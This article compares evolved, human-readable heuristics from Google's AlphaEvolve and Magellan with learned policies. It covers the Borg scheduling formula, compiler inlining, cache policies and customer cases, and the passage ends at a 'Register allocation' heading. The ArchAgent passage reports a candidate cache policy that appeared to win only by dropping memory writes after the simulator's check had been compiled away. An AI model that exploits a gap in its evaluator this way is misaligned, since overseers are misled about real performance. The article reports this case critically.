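# Running evolved, human-readable heuristics in production instead of learned policies

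## What evolved heuristics and learned policies are

A heuristic is a short decision procedure that gives good answers quickly without guaranteeing the best one. Data centres use heuristics to assign computing jobs to machines, and warehouses and operating systems use them for similar choices that recur too often to calculate exactly. Engineers have usually written heuristics by hand. A learned policy is instead a trained model, usually a neural network, that makes the decision itself. An evolved heuristic is ordinary code produced over repeated rounds in which a language model proposes changes, a computer scores the resulting programs, and the better ones are kept.

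Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems for evolving heuristics: FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023, and the more general AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025. By then Google had deployed a scheduling heuristic from an early version of AlphaEvolve across its data centres. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that Google preferred this code to a network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and had advantages in "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment".

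### Choosing a machine for a job

A scheduler is a program that assigns jobs to machines. When a job needs 3 units of memory and several machines have room for it, the scheduler has to choose one. Computer scientists study this choice as bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes (the jobs) into as few fixed-capacity bins (the machines) as possible. In the online version, each item must be placed before the next one appears. Bin packing is NP-hard even when all the items are known in advance, which means that nobody knows a fast method that finds the best packing in every case. An online scheduler also has to choose without knowing which jobs will come next.

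Three classical heuristics deal with this in different ways. First fit takes the first machine, in a fixed order, that has room. Best fit takes the machine that the job would leave fullest, and worst fit takes the one it would leave emptiest. Each opens a new machine only when no machine in use has room. Suppose every machine holds 10 units, machines A, B and C have 5, 3 and 8 units free, and jobs of 3, 8 and 5 units arrive in that order.

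| Rule | Job of 3 | Job of 8 | Job of 5 | New machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | A (2 left) | C (0 left) | new machine | 1 |
| Best fit | B (0 left) | C (0 left) | A (0 left) | 0 |
| Worst fit | C (5 left) | new machine | A (0 left) | 1 |

Best fit does better here, but it is easy to build a case where it loses. If two machines have 5 and 8 units free and jobs of 4, 5 and 4 units arrive in that order, best fit puts the first job in the machine with 5 free and the second in the machine with 8 free. That leaves gaps of 1 and 3 units, so the last job needs a new machine. Worst fit puts the first job in the machine with 8 free, and the other two jobs then fill the remaining space exactly.

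How well a rule packs depends on the sizes of the arriving items, and theory covers only some size distributions. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) cite a 1984 result showing that if sizes are spread evenly between zero and a limit of at most half a bin, first fit and best fit waste only a constant amount of space, with high probability, however many items arrive. They found no earlier analysis of even spreads that start above zero, where there are no tiny items to fill the gaps.

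All three rules can be written as a scoring function (also called a priority function), the part of a heuristic that gives each option a number so that the scheduler can pick the highest. For best fit, the score is the job's size minus the machine's free space. For the 3-unit job, machines A, B and C score −2, 0 and −5, so the scheduler picks B. Worst fit reverses the sign, so the scores are 2, 0 and 5 and the scheduler picks C. For first fit, the score is the negative of the machine's position in the list. Changing this one line of code changes how the scheduler behaves throughout, while the code that finds machines with room and places the job stays the same. That makes the scoring function a natural target for automatic search.

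Classical rules such as best fit are not enough when machines can run out of more than one resource. For example, suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 cores and 8 gigabytes free, and machine B has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free. Best fit by memory picks A, which would have no memory left. Best fit by cores picks B, which would have 2 cores left, compared with 6 on A. If the job goes to A, those 6 cores become stranded resources, meaning capacity that no job can use because the machine has run out of something else. If it goes to B, there is room for exactly one more job of the same kind. A scoring function for two resources must set how much leftover memory counts against leftover cores and how heavily to penalise an imbalance between them. Many functions could do this, including AlphaEvolve's heuristic for Google.

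### The same decision from a learned policy

A learned policy takes the same facts as a list of numbers: the job's request, the free capacity of each machine, and perhaps the length of the queue. The first layer of the network multiplies these inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. Usually, the last layer produces one number per machine, and the scheduler picks the machine with the highest number.

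From the outside, the network is also a scoring function. A network of a single unit, with a weight of +1 on the job's size and −1 on the machine's free space, computes best fit exactly. Useful networks have thousands or millions of weights, and the meaning of any one weight is less clear.

A training algorithm sets the network's weights. In reinforcement learning, the network places jobs in a simulator and receives a reward, such as a penalty for every new machine, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make choices that tend to precede good rewards more likely. Tracing a penalty back to its cause is difficult. In the table above, first fit opens a new machine at the third job, but the mistake was the placement of the first. Imitation learning avoids this problem by adjusting the weights until the network reproduces recorded decisions, which may come from an existing scheduler, experienced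 operators or an exact solver that is too slow for live use. However, a network trained only to copy these decisions can't be expected to improve on them.

A learned predictor has a more modest role than a learned policy. It estimates a quantity, and ordinary code uses the estimate to decide. Job duration is the obvious quantity to predict, because jobs end, whereas items in textbook bin packing stay where they are placed. A week-long job is a poor match for a machine whose other jobs will all finish within the hour, since it would keep an otherwise empty machine occupied. A model can estimate the duration from records of similar jobs, and a few lines of code can include the estimate in the score.

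The model will sometimes misjudge how long a job will take, and a bad estimate can cause a bad placement. But an engineer can compare each estimate with the job's actual running time. A policy's choice of machine is harder to check, because nobody observes what would have happened on the other machines. The arrangements can also be combined, for example by giving an evolved scoring function a learned prediction as one of its inputs.

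### How the search writes a program

Evolutionary program search needs a starting program and an evaluator, the simulator or benchmark that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. In AlphaEvolve, the user marks the blocks of code that may change. The starting version must run, but it can be as simple as a function that returns a constant. The system draws a parent program from a database and builds a prompt from it and a few other past programs, usually with their scores. A language model responds with an edit, typically a passage to find and its replacement. The system applies the edit, runs the new program through the evaluator and stores it in the database with its result. Sampling from the database favours high scorers but keeps dissimilar programs in circulation, so that the search does not settle on one idea too early. Users can also arrange the tests in stages, so that weak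 candidates are dropped before the tests that take more compute. Genetic programming, an older technique, ran much the same loop but altered programs with handwritten rules instead of a language model. Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch typically produced 10 to 20 lines of code after millions of language-model samples, while AlphaEvolve produced up to hundreds of lines after thousands.

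The language model is used only at design time. Engineers pick a program and install it in the production system, where it runs like any other code, without calling the model. A learned policy's training also happens in advance, but the trained network has to run for every decision.

The language model does not run in production, so its errors can get there only in code that scored well. Evaluation catches only the errors that the evaluator measures, although Novikov and colleagues write that it lets AlphaEvolve avoid any incorrect suggestions from the underlying model. A program that packs jobs tightly in the simulator will pass even if it handles badly a type of job that the simulator lacks. An evolved heuristic shares this weakness with a policy trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator, since both are fitted to whatever that simulator contains.

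### Readable and interpretable

Code is readable when a person can follow what each line does. Interpretable is a stronger term, which here means that a person can correctly predict what the method will do and explain why it performs as it does. The prediction requirement comes from *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016), a paper about helping people understand complex data through typical examples and the cases those examples miss. As quoted by Herrmann and Pallez, it considers a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results".

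Anyone who has the best-fit rule and the free space on machines A, B and C can name the choice for a job of 3 units in a few seconds, and can also work out that a job of 4 units would go to A instead. A person without a computer cannot do this for a network with a million weights. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses the term simulatability for a closely related property, which is that a person can take the inputs and step through every calculation in reasonable time.

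Lipton concluded from his definition that no type of model is interpretable by nature, because any type can grow too large for a reader to follow. A long enough list of rules may therefore be less transparent than a compact neural network. This problem also applies to evolved code. A reader can follow a fifteen-line program as a whole, but in a program of several hundred lines, which AlphaEvolve can produce, only the individual statements may be readable. If users request it, AlphaEvolve can favor simpler programs by having a language model grade candidates for qualities such as simplicity and adding the grade to the scores.

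Even a short heuristic can be hard to interpret. Herrmann and Pallez give an example that was not produced by a language model, a formula for ordering parallel computing tasks that Carastan-Santos and De Camargo published in 2017. It multiplies the logarithm of one property of the task by the number of nodes the task needs, then adds 870 times the logarithm of another property. Anyone can compute it with a calculator, but nothing in the formula explains the 870. In Lipton's terms, it is simulatable but not fully decomposable, because decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. Lipton also asks whether people understand the procedure that produced the model, as they do for linear regression, where training provably reaches a unique solution. Evolved heuristics do poorly by this criterion, because the search samples edits at random from a language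 model and there is no proof that a second run would find the same program or one as good.

Herrmann and Pallez then apply a harder test, which is whether someone who looked at an evolved program could have predicted that it would beat best fit. They conclude that most of the FunSearch-style programs they examined fail this test, even though the code is perfectly readable. The standard is arguably too demanding for some purposes. Every placement best fit makes is predictable, yet the two small examples above had opposite outcomes, and only the sizes of the jobs explain why. An operator who has to account for one odd placement only needs to predict single decisions, but an engineer who has to say whether the rule will still work after next year's change in the jobs needs to know where its advantage comes from, which readable code may not show.

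Readable code is still useful because it gives a reviewer places to start that a file of network weights doesn't. The reviewer can list every input the code uses, spot a division that fails when a machine has no free memory, or delete a line and rerun the simulator to see whether the line had any effect.

### The AI safety motive

Some researchers who worry about highly capable AI want people to be able to use a model's knowledge without running the model. The original statement of this proposal, called microscope AI, is *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, in which Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), set out the thinking of Chris Olah, then the head of an interpretability team at OpenAI. Developers would train a model to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and let people or simpler systems act on that knowledge, so that the model itself never acts.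 Olah added in the comments that he saw a much wider range of accident risks in agents trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained only on data. A network that places jobs on machines is very different from the systems he had in mind, but evolved heuristics loosely resemble microscope AI because the capable model does its work beforehand and does not run in production. However, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* places the value of a microscope in what people find inside the model and expressly not in its output, and evolved code is output. Olah also thought microscopes unlikely to compete with agents. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, used the game of go as a test. Strong go programs had changed how people play through the moves they recommended, but he knew of no new go knowledge that anyone had extracted from their internals. His example favours using a model's outputs,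 as evolved code does, though the safety benefit then depends on whether anyone understands the code.

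## Google's evolved scheduling heuristic and other production cases

The best-documented evolved heuristic in production helps Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, choose a machine for each new job. It is a few lines long, and Google has published the code. Novikov and colleagues describe the search, the tests and the gain in about a page of *AlphaEvolve*. They write little about how the function behaves, but it is short enough for a reader to work that out with a calculator.

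### How Google found and deployed it

To recover stranded resources, Novikov and colleagues treat job scheduling as vector bin packing, in which each bin has several capacities (here, CPU and memory) and an item must fit within all of them. The heuristic takes the job's CPU and memory requirements and the machine's free CPU and memory, and returns a priority score for the machine. It ranks only the machines that Borg has already found to be available and able to run the job. Borg then picks the machine with the highest score, "among other objectives" that the white paper does not list.

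Starting from Borg's existing heuristic, an early version of AlphaEvolve proposed changes, and a simulator of Google's data centres scored each version on historical snapshots of the fleet's workloads and capacity. A program can overfit such snapshots, so the team also tested the best function on recent workloads that were not used in the search. It beat the production heuristic on those too, and Google rolled it out to the entire fleet.

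Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. On average, the heuristic recovers 0.7% of Google's fleet-wide compute that would otherwise be stranded. When Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025, they wrote that the heuristic had been in production for over a year, so the rollout happened no later than spring 2024. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeated the 0.7% figure that December, when Google first offered the system to outside customers, but cited no new measurement.

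### What the function computes

The published function, in Python, is:

```python
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem

    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

Let x be the share of the machine's free CPU that the job requests, and y the share of its free memory. The function then returns

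score = −(x + y + y/x + x/y)

Every score is below −2, and the machine whose score is closest to −2 ranks first.

The sum x + y measures how much of the free capacity the job would use, so it is small on a machine with plenty of room. The other two terms, y/x and x/y, compare the job's ratio of memory to CPU with that of the machine's free capacity. If the job requests the same share of both resources, each term is 1 and they add up to 2, the minimum. If its share of the memory is eight times its share of the CPU, they add up to 8.125. The table shows the scores for a job that needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB of memory.

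| Free on the machine | x | y | x + y | y/x + x/y | Score | Left after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 CPUs, 320 GB | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 | −2.1 | 76 CPUs, 304 GB |
| 80 CPUs, 160 GB | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 2.5 | −2.65 | 76 CPUs, 144 GB |
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 4 CPUs, 16 GB |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −4 | nothing |
| 40 CPUs, 20 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.125 | −9.025 | 36 CPUs, 4 GB |

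The machine with 40 CPUs and 20 GB free comes last by a wide margin. After taking the job it would have 36 CPUs but only 4 GB of memory, too little for another job of the same kind, so most of those CPUs would probably go unused. The function therefore steers jobs towards machines whose ratio of free CPU to free memory is close to what the job needs, as Google wanted. In the two-resource example from the previous section, a job of 2 cores and 8 GB could go to machine A (8 cores and 8 GB free) or machine B (4 cores and 16 GB free). A scores −5.5 and B scores −3, so the job goes to B, which keeps room for another job like it.

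Among machines of the same shape as the job, the function ranks the roomiest first and the exact fit last. Best fit does the opposite and would send the job to the machine with 4 CPUs and 16 GB free, filling it completely. In textbook bin packing, that is the best possible placement because it wastes nothing. Novikov and colleagues do not explain why the reverse order suits Google's jobs, and write only that the function is "tailored to Google's workloads and capacity". Anyone can compute the scores, but a reader could not have learned from the code that it would recover 0.7% of the fleet. Herrmann and Pallez found the same gap between readable and interpretable code in other evolved programs.

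Extra room can outweigh a mismatch in shape. The machine with 80 CPUs and 160 GB free has only half as much memory per CPU as the job requests, yet it ranks above the perfectly shaped machine with 8 CPUs and 32 GB. The formula limits this trade. Borg has already excluded machines without enough room, so x and y never exceed 1, and lack of room can lower a machine's score by at most 2 points. The penalty for a mismatch in shape has no limit. Once a machine's free memory per CPU differs from the job's by a factor of more than about 3.7, it ranks below every machine of the right shape, even one that the job would fill completely.

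### What reading the code reveals

Novikov and colleagues mention none of the points below. They are deductions from the published lines.

The variable names are misleading. A residual is normally what remains, but `cpu_residual` is the share of the free CPU that the job requests, and `mem_residual` is the same for memory. Taking the names literally reverses the rule, because the function then appears to give its best scores to machines with little left over, which is best fit. The plot that Novikov and colleagues print beside the code doesn't correct this misreading, since its axes have the same two labels, but the worked numbers above do.

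The function also divides by zero if a job requests no CPU, because x is then 0 in y/x. A request for no memory causes the same problem in x/y. In ordinary Python, the function would stop with an error. In a language that treats the result as infinite, every machine would score minus infinity, so the function could not rank machines for that job. Google has not published how its production code handles zero. The surrounding code may replace a zero with a small minimum, or such jobs may never reach the function.

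Tiny CPU requests are legal but produce extreme scores. A job that needs 0.01 CPUs and 16 GB scores about −400 on the machine with 80 CPUs and 320 GB free. The ranking of machines still makes sense, because it depends almost entirely on which has the least free CPU per gigabyte of free memory. But if Borg adds this score to its other objectives, a number in the hundreds might outweigh them. Novikov and colleagues do not describe how Borg combines the objectives, so it is unclear whether this happens.

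The function's inputs don't include disk space, machine type or total capacity, so a small empty machine and a large, nearly full one get the same score if they have the same amounts free. They also don't include how long a job will run, although Google uses a learned predictor for that elsewhere in the same scheduler. The formula has no tuned constants, unlike the job-ordering formula with its unexplained 870, and because it uses only ratios, the score is the same whether memory is measured in megabytes or gigabytes.

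### Why Google chose code over reinforcement learning

Google gives better performance and the four practical advantages quoted earlier as its reasons for preferring code to reinforcement learning, but these reasons are not equally well supported. Novikov and colleagues consider the practical advantages essential in a system as critical as Borg.

Ease of deployment is the easiest of these claims to accept. The function needs four numbers and eight arithmetic operations per machine, and it replaced an existing function with the same role. A network would have required a file of weights and software that could run it quickly enough for every candidate machine. The score is also predictable, since anyone can calculate it by hand. Borg's final decision is less predictable because it also depends on other objectives, and an engineer would need to know all of them.

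A reader can find the division by zero without running the code, and an engineer can fix it with one extra line. No one could find the equivalent weakness in a network by reading its weights. But if everyone misses the fault, it may be more disruptive in readable code, because the printed function would stop on a zero, whereas a network would return some number and the scheduler would carry on.

The claim of better performance has the least published support. The scheduling section of the white paper gives no numbers for the reinforcement-learning alternative and does not describe its network, training or tests, so readers cannot tell how large the gap was or how much effort Google put into that alternative. In the announcement from the same week, Novikov and colleagues wrote only that the heuristic "leads to strong performance" and did not mention reinforcement learning. Google is in a good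 position to know which worked better, but outsiders cannot verify its claim.

Similar caution applies to the 0.7%. Google measured it on its own fleet with its own methods, and the white paper does not include the old heuristic, the simulator, a range of uncertainty, or a breakdown into CPU and memory. The figure is the improvement over Borg's previous heuristic, so it does not show how much of that improvement a skilled engineer could have obtained by adjusting the old function by hand, or how much a good learned policy would have added. Because the score is one of several objectives, the figure also reflects Borg as a whole, and another company's scheduler could gain more or less from the same code.

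### Other evolved heuristics in use

Google has since reported more evolved heuristics. The table below compares the Borg case with three others, using the gains that Novikov and colleagues claim in the white paper or a May 2026 update.

| Case | What the evolved code decides | Claimed gain | Compared with | Learned policy as the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borg | Which eligible machine to prefer | 0.7% of fleet compute recovered | Earlier production heuristic | Yes, but without published results |
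| Gemini training | How to split large matrix multiplications | 23% faster kernel, 1% less training time | Heuristic by Google's experts | None named |
| Spanner database | When and how to merge stored files | 20% less write amplification | Earlier heuristics | None named |
| FM Logistic warehouse | How to group and route order picking | 10.4% better routing efficiency | Earlier optimised solution | None named |

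The Gemini case is the best documented after Borg. Training Google's Gemini models involves multiplying very large matrices, and a specialised program called a kernel divides each multiplication into smaller tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. Engineers could either run a new search for every new shape, which interrupted their work, or write a rule by hand, which took deep knowledge of the hardware. AlphaEvolve wrote the rule for them. Novikov and colleagues collected shapes that kernel users had worked with, used half of them in the search and kept the other half for testing.

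This evidence is stronger than the evidence for Borg in one respect, because AlphaEvolve scored each candidate by timing it on real chips instead of relying on a simulator. A bad tile size also cannot make the result wrong, because it changes the order of the work but not the mathematics. Google's estimates of the labour saved are less precise. According to the white paper, the search replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments. In the announcement published the same week, the estimated saving was weeks of expert effort.

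Spanner, Google's distributed database, stores data in a log-structured merge tree, which writes new data to fresh files and later merges the files in the background. This merging, called compaction, copies data that is already on disk, so the database writes more than its users send. Write amplification is the ratio of data written to storage to data sent by users. If that ratio were 10, a 20% reduction would bring it down to 8. Compaction heuristics decide when to merge and which files to include. Merging less often reduces writes but usually leaves more files for each read to search, and Novikov and colleagues report only the reduction in writes. They give no workload, rollout date or code for this case.

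The same update lists better cache replacement policies among AlphaEvolve's contributions to Google's infrastructure. A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor, and a replacement policy decides which item to remove when the cache is full. The published work behind the claim appears to be research in a simulator, since *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two-day search in nearly the same words. Their system used AlphaEvolve to write policies for ChampSim, a program that simulates a processor running recorded workloads. On public traces from Google workloads, the policy from the two-day run made the simulated processor 8.2% faster than the standard rule of removing the least recently used item, compared with a 2.9% gain for the best earlier policy. Human researchers designed the competing policies in these tests, and the paper reports no deployment.

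ArchAgent also shows how much work remains after a search succeeds. A cache policy has to be built as circuitry, and ChampSim does not measure the chip area or speed of that circuitry. Gupta and colleagues told the language model to stay within 48 kilobytes of storage, but it sometimes exceeded the limit, and they had to inspect candidates by hand because they had no reliable automatic check for storage. One early policy seemed to beat the best human design by 3 to 4%, but it had dropped some writes to memory, which saved time that a real processor would have had to spend. ChampSim had a check against this, but the compiler removed it from the fast version that the search used.

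In compilers, Google's evolved heuristics compete with learned policies that are already in production. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) lists Android apps and mobile Chrome among the products built with those policies.

### A warehouse in Poland

The clearest production case outside Google comes from FM Logistic, which operates in more than 14 countries. Nawalgaria, writing with an FM Logistic engineer, describes its Polish warehouse as covering eight football fields, with more than 17,700 picking locations. Several dozen operators on electric trucks collect cartons there during each shift, passing dozens of locations on each tour. Finding the shortest route through a set of locations is the travelling salesman problem, which, like bin packing, has no known fast method that always finds the best answer.

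FM Logistic has to decide which orders to collect together before it can plan a route, and it describes its project mainly as this grouping problem. Its software combines 16 orders so that operators travel the shortest total distance. The company added AlphaEvolve to this system in early 2026, and Google says the new solution also saves more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. If that figure and the 10.4% cover the same trips, operators had previously travelled about 144,000 kilometres a year, or roughly 400 a day.

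Trans.info, a transport news site, reports that FM Logistic found the best-scoring result was not always suitable for a live warehouse, and that shorter routes could not be the only measure of success. Its team therefore had to specify process rules and constraints in detail for the evaluator. The algorithm it finally deployed improved on its earlier software, which it had already heavily optimised, by a little over 10%. None of these accounts mentions a learned policy as a candidate.

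### AlphaEvolve as a commercial product

Any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve since 9 July 2026. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain that the customer supplies a working starting program and an evaluator. Google's service sends candidate programs to the customer's own computers, which test them and return the scores. The customer is therefore responsible for what the evaluator measures and what it overlooks. In a companion post, Beyer (2026) promises customers "human-readable, optimized code", the same selling point that Google gave for Borg.

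Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote sixteen companies and research institutions, but few of them describe a heuristic that makes operational decisions. Several used AlphaEvolve to improve a trained model. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after the search tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. The retailer Coolblue reduced the error of its 28-day demand forecast by more than 5% with code that combined several regression models, using an evaluator that strictly penalized forecasting too little demand. The advertising group WPP is the only customer that lists neural networks among the methods it beat, and its winner was a new model architecture. In these cases the evolved code is readable, but the company still runs a trained model, so explaining a particular forecast requires studying both the model and the code that built it.

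The case of BASF, a chemicals company, is closer to a choice between code and a learned policy. BASF wanted a digital twin, a simulated copy of its supply network, and several attempts with deterministic models had failed. With AlphaEvolve, it obtained a model that reproduces its human planners' decisions. Imitation learning could have served the same purpose, but BASF does not mention in its statement whether it tried that. The model also simulates the planners rather than replacing them.

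Some of the other statements describe tests rather than production use. Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, reports that in early tests on benchmark datasets, forecasting accuracy improved by more than 22% and running time fell by more than 90%. The chipmaker Infineon says only that its initial experiments were positive. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, uses AlphaEvolve to find faster code, and its director of engineering, Dmitrii Batkovich, says that "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

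InfoQ's news report *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* points out that every performance figure came from Google or from a customer on Google's blog, and that there were no independent benchmarks. The customers featured in the launch are also likely to be those who had good results, so their cases don't show how often a search fails to beat the existing code. The article adds that every case had a number to optimise, such as distance or running time, and that teams without a clear measure of success would struggle to use the method.

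## Deciding whether a heuristic can match a learned policy

Readable code is an easy choice when it performs as well as a learned policy. Google claimed that it did for Borg, but published no figures for the reinforcement-learning alternative. It has published figures for compilers, where it already runs neural networks inside LLVM, an open-source compiler toolkit. For *Magellan*, Chen and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write C++ code for a decision that one of those networks makes, so the two can be compared directly.

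### Inlining and the network that does it

Inlining replaces a function call with a copy of the called function's code, which can make a program smaller or larger. Suppose a call takes 5 bytes and the function takes 40. If the function has one caller, inlining reduces the total from 45 bytes to 40, because the compiler can delete the original. If it has ten callers, inlining raises the total from 90 bytes to 400. But if every caller passes a constant that makes most of the function unnecessary, each copy might shrink to 3 bytes, for a total of 30. The compiler has to guess the effect on size before it makes the copies, and finding the best set of calls to inline is NP-hard.

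LLVM has a handwritten heuristic for inlining. In *MLGO*, Trofin, Qian and colleagues (2021) replaced it with a neural network when compiling programs that need to be small. They trained the network with reinforcement learning and with evolution strategies, a method that tries random variations of the weights and moves towards the ones that score well. The resulting programs were up to 7% smaller than those from LLVM's strongest size-reduction setting. Google Research's blog post *MLGO* (2022) reported that Google had deployed networks for inlining and for register allocation, another compiler decision. According to Chen and colleagues, the inlining network is in production for Chrome on mobile phones, the Fuchsia operating system and Google's Android search app.

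### What Magellan found

Program size is a convenient search target because it can be measured without noise. Chen and colleagues started from a function that never inlines anything and scored each candidate by the size of an internal Google search application. LLVM checks that inlining is legal before it runs either the network or the evolved code, so a bad decision can make a program larger but not incorrect.

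The search ran with two sets of inputs. When the code could use only the 38 facts that LLVM prepares for the network about the call and the two functions, it improved quickly and then levelled off. After a day and a half, it made the application 4.27% smaller than LLVM's own heuristic did. When the code could call any of LLVM's programming interfaces and compute its own facts, it started out worse but reached 5.23% in the same time.

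The search became more efficient when the language model wrote rules with named constants instead of choosing the numbers itself. Vizier, a Google tool for tuning parameters, then tried ten sets of values for each program. The search passed 5% in about five hours and 100 trials. The share of invalid candidates fell from over 65% to 13% because changing a constant does not require new code.

Chen and colleagues then compared the best program with the network. On versions of the search application from four consecutive months, the evolved code reduced the size by 5.75 to 5.95%, slightly more than the network. On more than ten production programs, the evolved code did better on most of them, but the average reductions relative to LLVM's heuristic were 8.79% for the evolved code and 8.52% for the network, which is close enough to call a tie.

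### What the 143 lines do

The evolved heuristic has 143 lines of logic, compared with 2,115 in LLVM's handwritten one, excluding comments and blank lines. It inlines functions with fewer than 10 instructions, and functions with up to 150 if they have only one caller. It also inlines functions that never write to memory more readily, because the compiler can often delete much of the copied code. For the rest, it adds up the instructions, counting 3 for a branch or a call, 2 for a memory access and 1 for a simple addition, and inlines the function if the total is below a threshold. The threshold starts at 25 and rises by 10 for each constant argument, among other adjustments.

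Chen and colleagues warn against treating short code as maintainable code. Their heuristic only has to make programs small, whereas LLVM's also has to make them fast, and they do not know whether an evolved heuristic that had to do both would stay short.

The published code gives another reason for caution, which Chen and colleagues don't mention. One rule adds 7 to the threshold when an argument's type matches what the function expects and subtracts 5 for some mismatches. They listed the mismatch penalty among the search's newly discovered features when they presented the work to LLVM developers in October 2025. But LLVM only accepts a direct call if the types match, so the penalty never applies and every argument adds 7. Adding 7 per argument may still be useful, since passing an argument usually takes an instruction, but the code's comments describe a different rule.

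The other problem is a faulty safeguard. For functions marked for small size, the code subtracts 20 from the threshold and tries to keep the result from falling below zero. The safeguard does nothing, because the variable is an unsigned integer and wraps around to about four billion instead of becoming negative. This does not happen with the present constants, but if a maintainer raised the 20 to 30, the compiler would inline marked functions with several callers and no arguments, no matter how large they were. A reader can find this bug in the code, but the size measurements would not show it.

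For inlining, Magellan used a language model to write the rules and a separate tool to tune their numbers. In *Re: Paper: Magellan* (2026), a critic on a compiler discussion forum objected that Google had only used a language model to select tuning parameters for a well-established optimisation. The optimisation is old, but the objection goes too far for inlining.

### Why the tie is hard to interpret

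The network in this comparison was about two years old, and Chen and colleagues did not retrain it, although the compiler and the programs had changed since. Google had trained it with evolution strategies on a large body of internal code and then refined it by imitation learning on one internal program. Chen and colleagues fitted the evolved code to a recent compiler, and the test on monthly versions covered only a few months of change.

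The two methods also optimised different measures. The network was trained to reduce the size of separately compiled pieces of a program, while Magellan scored the size of the finished program, after the linker had joined the pieces. A linker can discard duplicate and unused functions, so shrinking the pieces may not shrink the finished program, and only the finished program's size matters to users.

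The inputs also differed. The network receives the 38 prepared facts, while the best evolved code could examine anything in the compiler. Evolved code limited to the same 38 facts reached only 4.27%. If the network was only slightly behind the 5.75 to 5.95% on the monthly versions, it probably beat evolved code with the same inputs. This is uncertain because the feature-based search did not tune constants separately and the application versions may have differed. Still, the results suggest that the evolved code matched the network because it used better information, not because C++ suits the decision better than a network does.

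All of these differences favour the evolved code. Retraining the network on finished programs with more inputs might put it ahead, but Chen and colleagues did not run that experiment. They write that it is unclear which properties, if any, make evolved code competitive with neural policies, and when it would be the better choice. The comparison is still realistic for a company that would leave a network in place for two years, but it is much weaker evidence about what the best network could do.

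### Whether Google deployed the evolved inliner

In the October 2025 talk, Chen and colleagues called the evolved code "production ready", but the inliner they listed as in production was the neural one. A week later, *Add EvolutionInlineAdvisor* (Chen, 2025) proposed an addition to LLVM that would let users plug in an evolved inliner. The proposal does not describe the 143-line heuristic, only an empty framework that inlines nothing by default.

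Novikov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve had "provided insights" for compiler strategies that reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. That is close to Magellan's 8.79%, but they don't name Magellan or say that its code replaced the network. Google has also continued to develop the code that trains the networks, and its public change log lists new support for imitation learning and evolution strategies. The public evidence therefore shows that Magellan's heuristic matches the network in tests, but that the network is still used in production.

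### Making programs faster

Magellan also searched for inlining rules that make programs faster. This is harder because testing each candidate means running a realistic program, and running times vary between runs. Chen and colleagues built clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, with each candidate and measured how fast the resulting compiler ran. The baseline was LLVM's heuristic together with Google's other standard optimisations.

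A search that stalls does not prove that no good heuristic exists. Starting from a function that never inlines, a search with Gemini 2.5 Pro levelled off after 60 iterations with clang 2.4% slower than the baseline. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro, from the same starting point, did not beat the baseline in 100 iterations, which took about a week. Chen and colleagues then started Gemini 3 Pro from the best program the Gemini 2.5 Pro search had found, and with the same kind of tuning it finished 0.61% ahead of the baseline.

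The 0.61% needs confirmation because it comes from clang, the same program that guided the search, and Chen and colleagues report no test of this heuristic on other programs. They also don't report the measurement noise. A run of 100 iterations, with 40 sets of constants per iteration, measures 4,000 candidates. If each measurement had a random error of 0.2% (one standard deviation), the best of 4,000 equally good candidates would look about 0.7% faster than it was.

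The published heuristic also shows that the tuning had not finished. Vizier set the base threshold to 200, from a range of 10 to 200, and the multiplier for frequently executed calls to 10, from a range of 1 to 10. Both values are the maximum allowed, so better ones may lie above them. Vizier also set a penalty of 22 for functions that call themselves, but it has no effect because the surrounding code rejects such calls before they reach the heuristic.

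This test compared the evolved code only with the handwritten heuristic, not with a learned policy. Chen and colleagues write that neural inliners had beaten LLVM on speed only in small benchmarks and without the other optimisations. In the talk, they explained that it is difficult to model a performance reward for data-centre programs when training a network.

Another Google project shows how to control measurement noise. In *AI-PROPELLER*, Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used Magellan to improve a tool that rearranges machine code so that parts that run together are close together in memory. They turned off processor features that make timing irregular, fixed the clock speed and ran every candidate ten times, which reduced the variation between runs to 0.02 to 0.04%. Their search ran 1,200 trials in 2.7 days and made clang 1.6% faster than the best existing method did. The critic's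 objection applies better to this project, because the search mainly changed three constants and the rule for ordering the rearranged pieces. The resulting heuristic gave no gain on Google Search until Mamatha Ananda and colleagues retuned the constants for it, which produced a gain of 0.23%.

### Register allocation

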